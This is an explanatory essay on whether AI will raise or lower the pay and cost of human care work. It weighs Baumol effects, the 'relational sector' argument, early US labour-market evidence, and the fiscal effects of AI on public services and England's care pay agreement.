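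In a 2020 manuscript of their paper, Comin and colleagues find that price changes alone account for 27 percent of the shift from manufacturing to services that their model predicts within countries. They attribute the remaining 73 percent to income. The often-quoted figure of over 75 percent for income comes from an earlier version. Prices matter somewhat more in rich countries, where they account for 36 percent. The economist Timo Boppart, who studied the United States with a different model of demand, found that the effects of price and income were roughly equal.

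These results are about services in general, and the evidence on care is much less encouraging. When Comin and colleagues split the economy into nine sectors, community, social and personal services were less income-elastic than manufacturing in rich countries. Finance, insurance and real estate were by far the most income-elastic, followed by shops, hotels and restaurants. The data are a poor measure of care as a whole because they leave out government services, which presumably include a lot of public health care and education. A Dartmouth summary of the research, reprinted by INET, does describe demand for health and education as much more income-elastic than demand for goods. But growing demand for restaurants and insurance doesn't show that people will also want more home care as they get richer.

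*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) examines how much labour goes into what people buy, including suppliers' labour. Richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, so economic growth should raise labour's share of national income. But machines also get cheaper, and firms use them to replace workers. In the 2018 version of the paper, Hubmer found that the two effects roughly cancelled out until the early 1980s. Then the price of equipment relative to consumer goods began to fall by about 6 percent a year instead of 3 percent, and the replacement effect became stronger. If AI makes machine prices fall even faster, the replacement of workers may again outweigh the extra spending on labour-intensive goods and services.

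### The relational sector

*What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, makes the most developed case for optimism about demand. He expects AI to make ordinary goods so cheap that people spend more of their money on things they value partly because a human provides them. He calls this the relational sector and includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, tailors and live performers. Their work would be expensive compared with machine-made goods, but he sees this as an advantage of the cost disease because it keeps people employed.

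His argument combines the income effect with a psychological claim that people tire of having more goods but not of having what others want and can't have. Imas and Kristof Madarász found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group would be excluded from buying it. In an experiment Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44 percent in value when it was the only copy, and an AI-generated print gained 21 percent. Imas described the result differently in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that exclusivity made no difference to the AI print. In both accounts, exclusivity adds more to the value of human work.

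He also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said customers stayed longer because of comfortable seats and handwritten notes on cups.

Imas claims only that labour's share of national income won't shrink to zero, not that it will rise or even stay where it is. He expects the shift to work best in rich countries and is more worried about poorer ones that rely on making goods for export. He also calls the premise that AI can replicate most human production a "big if".

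### Do art prints tell us anything about bathing?

The experiments mostly measure how much people value exclusivity, which has little to do with why they buy care. People who need help washing want it whether or not their neighbours can have it too. A few parents may enjoy the prestige of a selective nursery, but most would be happy for every child in the street to have a place.

Imas told Patel that when there was only one copy in the art experiment, people valued the human-made print much more than the AI one. Perhaps they would also pay more for a human carer than for a machine that did the same job. But a family choosing care also worries about safety, reliability and who will come at weekends, whereas an art buyer has only the artist's involvement to consider. The Starbucks case is even weaker evidence, because the company changed its seats, cups and staffing together, so nobody can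 tell how much the baristas contributed.

The case for human carers is probably strongest in childminding. Parents are paying for a responsible adult's attention, and a toddler learns to talk and play partly from that attention. The case is less clear for help with meals. Some people would miss the company if a robot fed them, while others would be glad to eat without another person's help. A machine might embarrass an old man less than a stranger would when he needs help bathing. These are guesses, and preferences could also vary a great deal from person to person.

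Better evidence would come from asking people how much extra they would pay for a human to do one task when machines do everything else. Imas says economists don't have such data and can't yet say which jobs are relational. He gives the example of a doctor whose paperwork is automated but who still delivers the diagnosis and comforts the patient. The human part of that job is easy to separate from the rest, but an aide provides company while doing the physical work. If a machine did the lifting and washing, a family would have to decide whether to pay somebody mainly for company.

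Income also affects care differently from art. A frail woman doesn't need more showers when her family's income doubles, but the family might pay for longer visits, a night carer or somebody to take her out. Parents might want smaller groups at nursery. Spending of this kind could grow a lot, since many people currently get less care than they need, but only if families prefer extra hours of care to other things they could buy.

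### Are today's rich a guide to tomorrow's?

Very rich people buy handmade clothes, cooked-to-order meals and private tuition, and Imas thinks this shows what other people will want when they are rich. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, disagrees. In a comment on Imas's essay, he writes that since the Dark Ages, the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on things valued for the human who makes or provides them. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending on human performers is still close to zero, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy. He gave Patel the example of a Mongolian in the distant past who knew only horses,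 yogurt, yurts and singers. The Mongolian might have predicted that automation would soon give people enough of the first three, and that they would then spend all their money on singers.

Comparing rich and poor people today shows what people do with more money when the range of products is fixed, but AI will probably expand that range. A future family with a billionaire's income might spend it on drugs that slow ageing, or on something nobody has thought of yet.

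Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, because care, education and hospitality are far larger and already part of the relational sector. In his essay, he counts nearly 50 million American jobs in such work. He also argues that craftsmen lost out to factories when most people were too poor to turn down a cheap shirt or chair. He thinks demand for human work could recover once these goods cost almost nothing.

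Trammell is right that today's rich are a poor guide to future spending, but his objection applies more strongly to singers than to carers. New products can easily draw people away from concerts, but they can't replace a nursery in the same way, because a toddler still needs looking after. If families spend more on new products, though, the share of their income spent on care could still fall.

Carers wouldn't necessarily become poorer if care took a smaller share of spending. If incomes grew tenfold while care's share of spending fell from 10 to 5 percent, spending on care would still grow fivefold. If the number of carers stayed the same and wages were the only cost, carers' pay would also rise fivefold in real terms, but it would halve relative to the average income.

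### Will the pay for human skills overtake the pay for cognitive ones?

Wong argues that AI can't learn what people learn by living through situations, and he uses a model to predict how this will affect pay. The model divides skill into knowledge that can be written down and skill that comes from personal experience, such as noticing that a patient who says "I'm fine" isn't. Some tasks need both, and in the model AI can't perform them at any price. For example, a doctor giving bad news has to understand both the disease and the patient.

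As AI makes everything else cheap, more spending goes to the tasks that only people can do, and the price of experience-based skill rises. Wong calls this a Baumol effect. In his main scenario, ordinary cognitive skill and experience-based skill both start at a price of 1. The price of ordinary cognitive skill dips to 0.94 while AI takes over routine work, then rises to about 3.3. The price of experience-based skill rises to about 4.5.

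The prediction holds only if people are unwilling to replace expensive human services with cheap AI ones, and if the tasks that stay human depend more on experience than on book knowledge. Wong assumes the second condition because AI has so far made most progress on work such as coding and drafting. If he reverses that assumption, cognitive skill becomes 36 percent more expensive relative to experience-based skill, instead of 28 percent cheaper. The size of the gain also depends heavily on how many tasks stay human. The price of experience-based skill rises about fifteenfold if a quarter of tasks do, but only to about 2.6 times its starting level if 65 percent do. Wong warns against treating the largest figure as a precise forecast.

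These are prices of skills, not carers' wages. In the model, a representative worker has both skills and decides how much of each to acquire. The model omits home care aides earning 70 percent of the median wage, Medicaid rates, and former office workers applying for aides' jobs. Aides already use a lot of the skill that Wong expects to become valuable, but employers pay them little for it because many other people could do the job. His prediction is more convincing for nurses, because their work combines both kinds of skill and licensing limits the number of competitors.

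### When families do the work themselves

People can want more care without hiring anyone, because relatives can provide it unpaid, especially one-to-one care such as looking after an elderly parent at home.

An hour of one-to-one care can't cost less than the carer's hourly pay unless somebody subsidises it. Suppose a daughter earns $40 an hour and pays a quarter of it in tax. If an aide earns $28 an hour, 70 percent of the daughter's wage, the daughter has to work 56 minutes to pay for an hour of help. If the aide's pay rises to $40, she has to work 80 minutes. She would then do better to take the hour off and look after her mother herself, unless the work needs skills she lacks or she would much rather be at her job.

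Private demand for home care depends on customers earning a good deal more than carers. If carers' relative pay rose, as it does in the more optimistic models, some families would stop hiring them. Demand for nurseries is less sensitive to carers' pay because each carer looks after several children. With four toddlers per carer, a parent pays for a quarter of a carer's time per child, or three quarters for three children.

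AI could also give people more time for unpaid care. Someone who has lost an office job gives up no pay by staying at home with the children, and shorter working weeks would also give people who keep their jobs more time for care. Nurseries could then lose customers while more people apply to work in them.

### When a machine is good enough

Even people who prefer a human carer will compare prices. If a robot provides night care for $10 an hour and a family would pay twice as much for a person, the carer can charge up to $20. If the robot's price falls to $2 and the family will still pay only double, the carer can charge at most $4, and no carer will work for that. A preference for humans therefore protects pay only if families will pay a substantial amount extra for a person, however cheap the robot becomes. The percentages from the art experiment can't show whether they will.

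Preferences may also change as people get used to machines. Imas acknowledges that some people expect patients to eventually consider AI therapists better than human ones. He suggests that evolution might work against this, because people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. Even if he is right, evolution takes many generations, which is too slow to keep today's care workers in demand over the next few decades.

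### When the gains go to a few owners

The family in the first example buys more care because its income has doubled. If the gains from AI go mainly to shareholders, most families won't have that extra income to spend. Suppose AI adds $1 trillion a year to national income. If 100 million households share it equally and spend 5 percent of it on care, that $50 billion would employ 1.25 million carers at $40,000 each. If 10,000 owners receive it all, each would have to hire 125 carers to create as many jobs.

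A milder rise in inequality might help low-paid workers, because high earners buy a lot of services. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* (Comin, Danieli and Mestieri, 2026) models the United States with richer households spending more on things that require either high-skill or low-skill work. In the model, rising and more unequal incomes explain 210 percent of the increase in low-skill workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, meaning these wages would have risen about twice as much if nothing else had held them back. A quarter of the effect came from greater inequality and the rest from higher average incomes. An earlier version by Comin and Mestieri found the mechanism similarly important in Western Europe.

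This is evidence that customers' incomes can raise the wages of low-paid workers, but low-skill work includes cleaning and catering as well as care. Hubmer found that inequality added at most a tenth as much to demand for labour-intensive goods as rising average incomes did. There were also many high earners in that period, and many of them worked long hours and had children, so they had good reasons to hire help.

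The owners of AI companies might not spend much of their gains. Patel points out that the richest people keep most of their wealth invested, and Trammell adds that those who save the most will end up owning the most. In the past, investment also created jobs, because people had to build the factories. If robots build the data centres, that money may not reach workers. Imas answers that if people had enough of what capital produces, returns on investment would be lower and the rich would spend more. He doesn't predict this, and he concedes that the argument fails if the rich value accumulating wealth for its own sake.

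## Have pay and prices in care moved since generative AI arrived?

So far, there is no clear sign that generative AI has raised or lowered pay or prices in care, though AI has probably made some office jobs harder for young people to get. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four years ago. Home care aides' pay in the United States has risen much faster than pay in most jobs since 2019, but most of the increase came by May 2023, when few workplaces had used AI for long.

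### What each effect would look like

A Baumol effect and crowding would change pay, recruitment and prices in different ways.

| | Baumol effect from AI | Crowding caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real pay in jobs that use AI heavily | Rises | Stagnates, or the jobs disappear |
| Recruitment in care | Hard until employers raise pay | Easier |
| Care workers' real pay | Rises | Falls, or rises slowly |
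| Care workers' relative pay | Stays about the same | Falls relative to similar jobs |
| Relative price of care | Rises | Rises less, or falls |

The number of care jobs could grow in both cases, so the change in pay at the same time is more informative.

The Baumol effect may also be too small to notice. In Carpena and Galle's model, care would become less than 5 percent more expensive. The effect of crowding on pay could be much easier to see, since in the earlier example a 10 percent increase in the number of carers cut pay by 17 percent.

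### Home care pay since 2019

The official American pay survey tracks changes in aides' median pay. Its annual figures are hourly rates multiplied by the hours in a full-time year, so part-time aides earn less than these figures.

| Month | Aides' median annual pay | Average rise per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | $25,280 | – |
| May 2023 | $33,530 | 7.3% |
| May 2024 | $34,900 | 4.1% |
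| May 2025 | $35,800 | 2.6% |

Over the six years, aides' pay rose by 41.6 percent, compared with 24.5 percent in the median occupation, according to Wagedex, a website that republishes the official figures. Aides' pay rose about 14 percent relative to pay in the median occupation. But their pay started low, and PHI reports that 36 percent of direct care workers live in low-income households.

Baumol's model doesn't predict a gain like this, because in the model care workers' pay only keeps up with everyone else's. American consumer prices rose by about 25 percent over the same period, and pay in the median occupation barely kept up. Care employers had hardly any increase in real pay elsewhere to match, so something else must have pushed up aides' pay.

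The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause. Nearly 80 percent of the increase had happened by May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, and aides' pay has risen more slowly since then. The turning point is approximate because the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines six rounds of surveys over three years and adjusts the older answers to the current date.

The next table compares a few occupations in the latest year of data.

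| Occupation | Rise in median pay, May 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Preschool and daycare managers | 5.4% |
| Financial managers | 3.0% |
| All jobs | 3.0% |
| Home care aides | 2.6% |
| Computer and information systems managers | 2.3% |

Pay rises show no obvious pattern by AI exposure. Financial managers, who do a lot of work that AI can speed up, got the same rise as the median worker. The figure for daycare managers is weak evidence that childcare pay is improving, because their mean pay rose by only 3.4 percent and managers' pay is a poor guide to what carers earn.

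### The cost of an hour of care

Wages make up most of the cost of home care, so pay gives a rough idea of how that cost has changed. If aides spend the same share of their time with clients as they did in 2019, the labour cost of an hour of care has risen by about 42 percent, about 13 percent more than consumer prices. Home care has therefore become relatively more expensive to provide, mostly because aides' pay has risen faster than other people's.

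What customers pay can follow a different path, because it also depends on Medicaid rates and subsidies.

AI should eventually raise the relative price of care by making other things cheaper, but for now it is pushing some prices up. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Software prices have risen too, and together these increases have raised headline inflation. Some of the software increase may reflect added AI features, in which case customers are getting more for the higher price. If anything, the AI boom has so far made care look slightly cheaper relative to everything else.

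The link between productivity and pay also looks weak. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that American output grew by 1.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while hours worked rose by only 0.3 percent. Pay rose by 2.6 percent, but inflation cancelled out the gain. Labour's share of output fell to 52.8 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947.

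The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains came mostly from older automation and restrained hiring, and that AI contributed little. Workers outside care got no real pay rise, so care employers had none to match.

### Fewer openings for young office workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed employment in each group by age.

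There was no sign of widespread job losses in the sample. Total employment rose by about 6 percent after November 2022, and even the group of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones.

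Employers mostly made these cuts by hiring fewer young people, while the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. The declines were largest where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among older workers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

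Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. Jobs exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing that advantage before ChatGPT appeared, but the decline continued well past the point where it had cancelled out the boom. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 to 9 percentage points. That adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, though, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college.

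The pattern is much weaker in a national survey, which is a bigger reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 percentage points in ADP's payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of ADP's sample than of the economy as a whole. Carollo and colleagues find AI's labour market effects "small and somewhat mixed" and think most of the transition is still to come.

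In occupations with few graduates, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell behind for workers up to the age of 30, not just for the youngest. Experience may therefore protect a clerk without a degree less than it protects a graduate. This matters for home care, which employs mostly people without degrees, because such a clerk is more likely than a graduate to consider becoming an aide.

### Has AI slowed pay?

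Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in the more exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Their data exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, so the researchers could have missed cuts in those.

In September 2026, news reports linked AI to slower American wage growth. The reports drew on a July study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo. They analysed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on an index based on how people use Anthropic's Claude. They then compared the change in real pay in these occupations after 2023 with the change in other occupations.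 This difference-in-differences design removes permanent differences between occupations and anything that affects all of them in the same year.

Edlich and Slok report a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" in occupations highly exposed to AI and no detectable effect on employment. That could mean, for example, that wages grew 1.87 percent instead of 2 percent. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) gives a far larger effect of 6.7 percentage points. The study's estimate of the total loss supports the larger figure, since $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers is about $4,800 each, or roughly 7 percent of average American pay.

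The estimated effect was larger for the lowest-paid quarter, at 10.7 percent, and largest for service workers, at 24.3 percent. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. The result for service workers can therefore rest on only a few occupations, and home care is unlikely to be one of them, since aides do little work that a language model could do.

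Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, told CNBC that the sample was too small to be convincing. He added that if AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies can spend the savings elsewhere and raise demand for other workers. If he is right, part of the measured gap could come from a Baumol effect that raises pay in less exposed jobs, rather than from harm to office workers. Higher minimum wages would also widen the gap by raising pay in those jobs.

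The same report quotes Daron Acemoglu, who sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or group. But he expects it to affect American workers more through lower pay than through lost jobs, because the country has a flexible labour market and a weak safety net. *AI Boom Yet to Alter Labor Force or Wages, Says Report* (Mallett, 2026) also describes research that found no noticeable effect on American jobs or wages since 2019.

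Exposure alone can't predict how pay will change. David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed over 40 years. The number of accounting clerks fell 32 percent, but their pay rose 39 percent. The number of inventory clerks grew 175 percent, and their pay fell 13 percent. Autor argues that technology can take over either the expert part of a job or the routine part. When it takes over the expert part, more people can do what is left. So an aide who uses AI to do some of a nurse's tasks might not earn more if thousands of other aides can do the same.

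For nurses and teachers, the pay of other graduates matters most. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) finds that graduates' pay advantage shrank from 0.626 to 0.575 between 2022 and 2026. If those figures are logarithms, as is usual, graduates went from earning about 87 percent more than other workers to about 78 percent more. The study attributes roughly 28 percent of the fall to slower pay growth in occupations exposed to AI. That share would lower graduates' relative pay by about 1.4 percent, leaving hospitals and schools with slightly less to compete with. This small effect is the first sign in these data that AI might be worsening nurses' and teachers' other job options.

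### Where do the displaced workers go?

Employers have already cut staff in call centres. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide employment in the industry is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight straight quarters. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

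Revelio Labs also looked at where former call-centre workers in middle-income countries went. Of those who moved to a new kind of job, 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The rest, nearly 40 percent, went into other kinds of work, only some of which could be care.

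The results fit Fan's finding that people mostly move between jobs that need similar skills. They are weaker evidence about aides in Ohio or Manchester, because an agent in a middle-income country would need a visa to work there. The decline is also not universal. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes many call centres and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing.

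In the American payroll data, employers mainly stopped hiring young people rather than laying them off. Any crowding in care would therefore come more from young people who never got an office job than from laid-off office workers. The two groups of occupations most exposed to AI accounted for about 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25. Their decline cut total employment at that age by about six percentage points, and growth in less exposed jobs offset about four of those points. Some of that growth may well have been in care. But the figures count jobs in each group and don't follow individuals, so they can't show whether anyone became a care aide after failing to find office work.

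### Other reasons for care pay to change

The population is ageing, which increases demand for care whatever happens with AI. Haver Analytics found in September 2025 that employment in health and social care had grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023. It attributes this to ageing and the backlog of treatment left by the pandemic. Rising demand could be mistaken for the Baumol effect, because it also raises the number of jobs and the cost of care.

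Minimum wages probably explain part of the increase in aides' pay. In California, both the median aide and the aide at the tenth percentile earned $16.50 an hour in May 2025, the state's legal minimum, according to Wagedex. An increase in that minimum therefore raises pay for at least 40 percent of the state's roughly 970,000 aides, who make up more than a fifth of the national total. The legal minimum has a similar influence on care pay in England, so in both places crowding would show up mainly as more applicants per job.

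Labor shortages after the pandemic best fit the timing of the changes in aides' pay. In 2021 and 2022, care agencies had to compete for workers with shops, warehouses and other employers of every kind. The federal government also gave states extra Medicaid money for home care, which they could use to raise pay. As both pressures eased, aides' pay rises would have slowed even without AI.

Stricter immigration rules could be hiding an effect of AI on care pay. They reduce the number of people available for care work, as when Britain ended its visa route for care workers abroad. If office workers displaced by AI took care jobs, the two changes might cancel out and leave pay unchanged.

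### More aides, but no relative pay rise

The number of home care aides in the United States rose 17 percent, from about 3.7 million in May 2023 to 4.3 million in May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects the same percentage growth for the whole decade from 2024 to 2034. The two growth rates are based on different ways of counting workers, but the recent growth is clearly fast.

In the latest year, the number of aides rose by about 7 percent, while their pay slipped by about 0.4 percent relative to the median for all jobs. Demand for aides and the supply of workers therefore seem to have grown at similar rates, since growth in demand alone would have raised aides' relative pay and growth in supply alone should have lowered it noticeably. Ageing explains the demand, but the source of the extra workers is less clear. AI may have kept some of them out of office jobs, but a 0.4 percent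 fall in relative pay is too small to be evidence that workers are crowding into care.

A sudden wave of newcomers would be easier to detect. The Bureau projects about 766,000 openings for aides a year, mostly to replace people who leave. If a sixth of American customer service representatives, about 430,000 people, looked for home care work in the same year, they would increase the usual inflow by more than half. Agencies would notice the extra applicants before the effect appeared in the pay survey.

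The best test would be to repeat Autor and Dorn's comparison of local labour markets, leaving out states such as California, where the legal minimum sets the typical aide's pay. If AI is pushing workers into care work, aides' pay should lag most, and care vacancies should be easier to fill, in places that had many call-centre and clerical jobs in 2022. If AI is causing a Baumol effect instead, aides' pay should rise fastest, and vacancies should be hardest to fill, where AI has raised the pay of other local workers.

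## Who pays for dearer care, and can governments raise its pay?

If AI makes workers in other jobs more productive and raises their pay, care employers can match it only if somebody pays more for care. A private nursery has to charge parents more. Where taxes fund the care, ministers or councils decide whether to spend more, and if they refuse, care workers' pay falls behind.

Britain faced such a decision in 2024. Independent pay review bodies recommended a 5.5 percent rise for millions of public employees, including teachers and National Health Service (NHS) staff. Econlib's *Baumol’s Cost Disease Comes to Britain* notes that, as in Baumol's theory, the rises didn't depend on those workers becoming more productive. The rises accounted for about half of the £20 billion shortfall that the new finance minister said she had inherited.

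### Why public services get dearer even when they automate too

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, by the economists Spencer Bastani, Georg Graetz, Bernat Pla and Oskar Nordström Skans, estimates what AI could do to such budgets in the European Union. Their model has a market sector and a tax-funded public sector, which covers education, health, social work, public administration and defence. All workers earn the same wage, W.

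As in other task models, machines do a share I of the tasks. That share is I_m in the market sector and I_s, which is smaller, in public services. Doing one unit of a task costs R/A_K by machine, where R is the rent on a unit of capital and A_K is how much work that unit does. The cost of one unit of a sector's output is:

P = (R/A_K)^I × W^(1 − I)

Bastani and colleagues set the price of market goods at 1, so they measure everything else in market goods. Competition keeps that price equal to cost, and solving for the wage gives:

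ln W = ln(A_K/R) × I_m/(1 − I_m)

Putting this wage into the cost of public services gives their cost in market goods, P_s:

ln P_s = ln(A_K/R) × (I_m − I_s)/(1 − I_m)

Machines are cheaper than people at the tasks they can do, so ln(A_K/R) is positive. If only the market sector automates, the gap I_m − I_s grows and 1 − I_m shrinks, so public services become more expensive. If both sectors automate by the same number of percentage points, the gap doesn't change, but public services still become more expensive because 1 − I_m shrinks. Automation raises the wage, and this raises costs more in public services because they need more labour per unit of output than the market sector does.

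In the European data, machines do about 54 percent of market tasks and 22 percent of public-service tasks by this measure. Raising both shares by five percentage points makes public services about 0.9 percent more expensive. By the same equations, the same increase raises output per hour by about 15 percent in the market sector but 9 percent in public services, because five points is a larger share of the work people still do in the market sector.

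### A richer economy with a bigger deficit

In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of market tasks and 2.5 percent of public-service tasks. Each newly automated task initially costs 20 percent less. If labour's share of income kept falling at the pace of recent decades, a change this large would take 25 to 50 years, but AI could cause it much sooner. Bastani and colleagues present the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast.

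The result depends on how much care, schooling and other services governments provide. They might provide as much as households would buy with their own money, or they might freeze the amount. The table shows both cases, and a third in which firms can't obtain more capital.

| Change after automation | Services follow demand | Services frozen | Services follow demand, no extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|
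| Output | +12% | +14% | +0.6% |
| Wages, in market goods | +2.8% | +2.8% | −9.4% |
| Cost of a unit of public services, in market goods | +1.5% | +1.5% | −5.6% |
| Amount of public services | +11% | 0 | about +4% |
| Deficit before interest, as a share of value added | +0.87 points | −1.54 points | +0.47 points |

When services follow demand, the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of value added, even though the economy grows by 12 percent. This increase is about two thirds of the rise in age-related public spending that the European Commission projects for 2022 to 2070.

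The Baumol effect causes less than 0.1 points of the rise, and most of the rise comes from lost tax on labour. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 points, and European governments tax labour income at 37 percent but capital income at 19.6 percent. Multiplying 4.5 by the difference in tax rates gives 0.79 points. Governments collect more tax than before, but revenue grows more slowly than the economy, while spending on services grows as fast as the economy does.

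Bastani and colleagues may understate the Baumol effect, because they assume that demand for public services grows only in proportion to income. They cite evidence from American health care that demand may grow faster than income.

If governments freeze services instead, the deficit falls, but people get no extra care or teaching while their private consumption grows by 17 percent. Governments could also expand public services by 7.3 percent, about two thirds of the growth people would want, without adding to the deficit.

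When public services follow demand, automating them faster doesn't stop the deficit from rising. It rises by 0.92 points if the public sector automates as fast as the market sector, compared with 0.83 points if the public sector doesn't automate at all. Automation makes services cheaper to provide, but the extra income goes to the owners of capital, who pay less tax on it than workers would. If AI instead augments nurses or teachers, making them more productive, services get cheaper without moving income from labour to capital, and the deficit falls.

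In the case with no extra capital, which resembles the short run, machines become scarce and cost more to rent. Displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, and wages fall by 9 to 10 percent. Care workers would then be poorer in absolute terms, but care would be cheaper relative to market goods, as the nursery arithmetic implies.

The model has a single wage for everyone, so it can't show governments holding down care pay in particular, but a rough calculation gives the savings from holding down pay across public services. In the main scenario, that pay is about 14 percent of value added. If governments withheld the 2.8 percent rise that other workers get, and nobody left, they would save a little under 0.4 percent of value added, minus the income tax they would have collected on the rise. That covers less than half of the extra deficit, but it may still tempt governments because nobody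 has to vote for a tax increase.

### Can growth still pay for care?

These results fit Baumol's view that a society with growing productivity can afford more expensive services. In the main scenario, the taxes needed to close the deficit would take only about 8 percent of the extra output, provided that they didn't discourage work or investment. But existing tax rates don't collect enough of that output to close the deficit.

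*Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state* (Andersen and Kreiner, 2016) proves a version of Baumol's argument for a country whose people differ in earning ability. Suppose wages total 100 and taxes take 30 of that to pay for public services. If productivity then rises by 10 percent in the market sector but not in services, wages rise to 110 and the same services cost 33.

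If the government taxes away the whole gain of 10, people can still buy as many goods as before. The government pays 3 more for services and has 7 left. It can return the money, or it can provide 21 percent more services without anyone having fewer goods. People have no reason to work less, because their take-home pay per hour is the same as before.

Spending the whole surplus on services would raise the average tax rate in this example from 30 to 36 percent. Voters might object even though none of them would be worse off. Bergh (2016), in *The Future of Welfare Services*, similarly concluded that the cost disease did not immediately threaten the finances of the Nordic welfare states but did matter for distribution and political support.

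Andersen and Kreiner's result also requires an income tax that the government can adjust separately at every income level, and they acknowledge that real tax systems may be less flexible. Their model also has no capital, which is a bigger limitation when applying it to AI. All the gains in the model go to wages, so an income tax can cover them all. Bastani and colleagues get a worse result mainly because much of the gain goes to capital.

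Governments could also free up money by slowing the growth of pensions and other cash benefits, which the deficit figures assume grow as fast as the economy. Bastani and colleagues calculate that if these benefits rose only with prices or wages, their share of value added would fall by 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the main scenario. That would more than cover the extra deficit, but pensioners would fall behind as the country got richer.

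Britain is planning such a trade. Its "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 percent. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, will alter the lock from April 2030 and use the savings to help fund a National Care Service, which would provide free personal care for older people. Pensioners as a group would bear some of the cost, and those who need a lot of care would gain the most. Free care would also increase demand, so the service would need more staff as well as more money.

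### A negotiated pay floor in England

England is also preparing a fair pay agreement for adult social care, which employs 1.5 million people. Unions and employers will negotiate minimum pay and conditions for the whole sector. Councils buy most of this care from thousands of competing firms. A firm that raises pay on its own risks losing contracts to cheaper rivals, but an agreement that covers every firm removes that risk.

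The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues more broadly that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position. It attributes slow American wage growth to weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage rather than to technology. But even a stronger union can't get money from a care home whose fees are fixed, so England's plan combines bargaining with funding.

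The government has set aside £500 million for councils in the agreement's first year. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Fair pay agreement consultation impact assessment* (2025) estimates that this could support a pay rise of 2.8 percent on top of any rise that would have happened anyway. The total cost in 2028/29 would be £960 million.

| Who pays in 2028/29 | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Councils | £500 million |
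| NHS | £160 million |
| Households | £300 million |

For the median care worker, a 2.8 percent rise is about 35p an hour. It would raise a full-time care worker's pay from 63 to about 65 percent of the British full-time median. For the same money, the negotiators could instead set a minimum wage for direct care workers 68p an hour above the legal minimum, or give qualified staff an extra £1,500 to £3,000 a year.

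For each extra £1 of pay, the state would recover about 35p through higher taxes and lower benefit payments. But that money would go to central government, while councils pay more than half of the bill.

Better pay also makes staff easier to keep. The Department of Health and Social Care cites research finding that a 1 percent pay rise increases the number of people willing to work in the sector by 1.8 percent. It expects about 30,000 fewer workers to leave their jobs in the first year. Recruiting each replacement costs about £4,800, so care firms would save roughly £160 million. That is less than a fifth of the extra labour cost, which explains why firms don't raise pay themselves.

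How much care is provided would depend on the funding. If the money covers the full cost, care could expand, because firms would find it easier to fill their vacancies. People who pay for their own care may buy less and rely more on relatives, but this effect should be small. Prices would rise by roughly 3 percent at most, which would reduce private purchases by about 1.5 percent if the price elasticity is 0.5. If councils receive too little money, firms may cut jobs, make staff work harder or close. The Homecare Association supports the principle of fair pay agreements but warns that one without matching funding would destabilise services.

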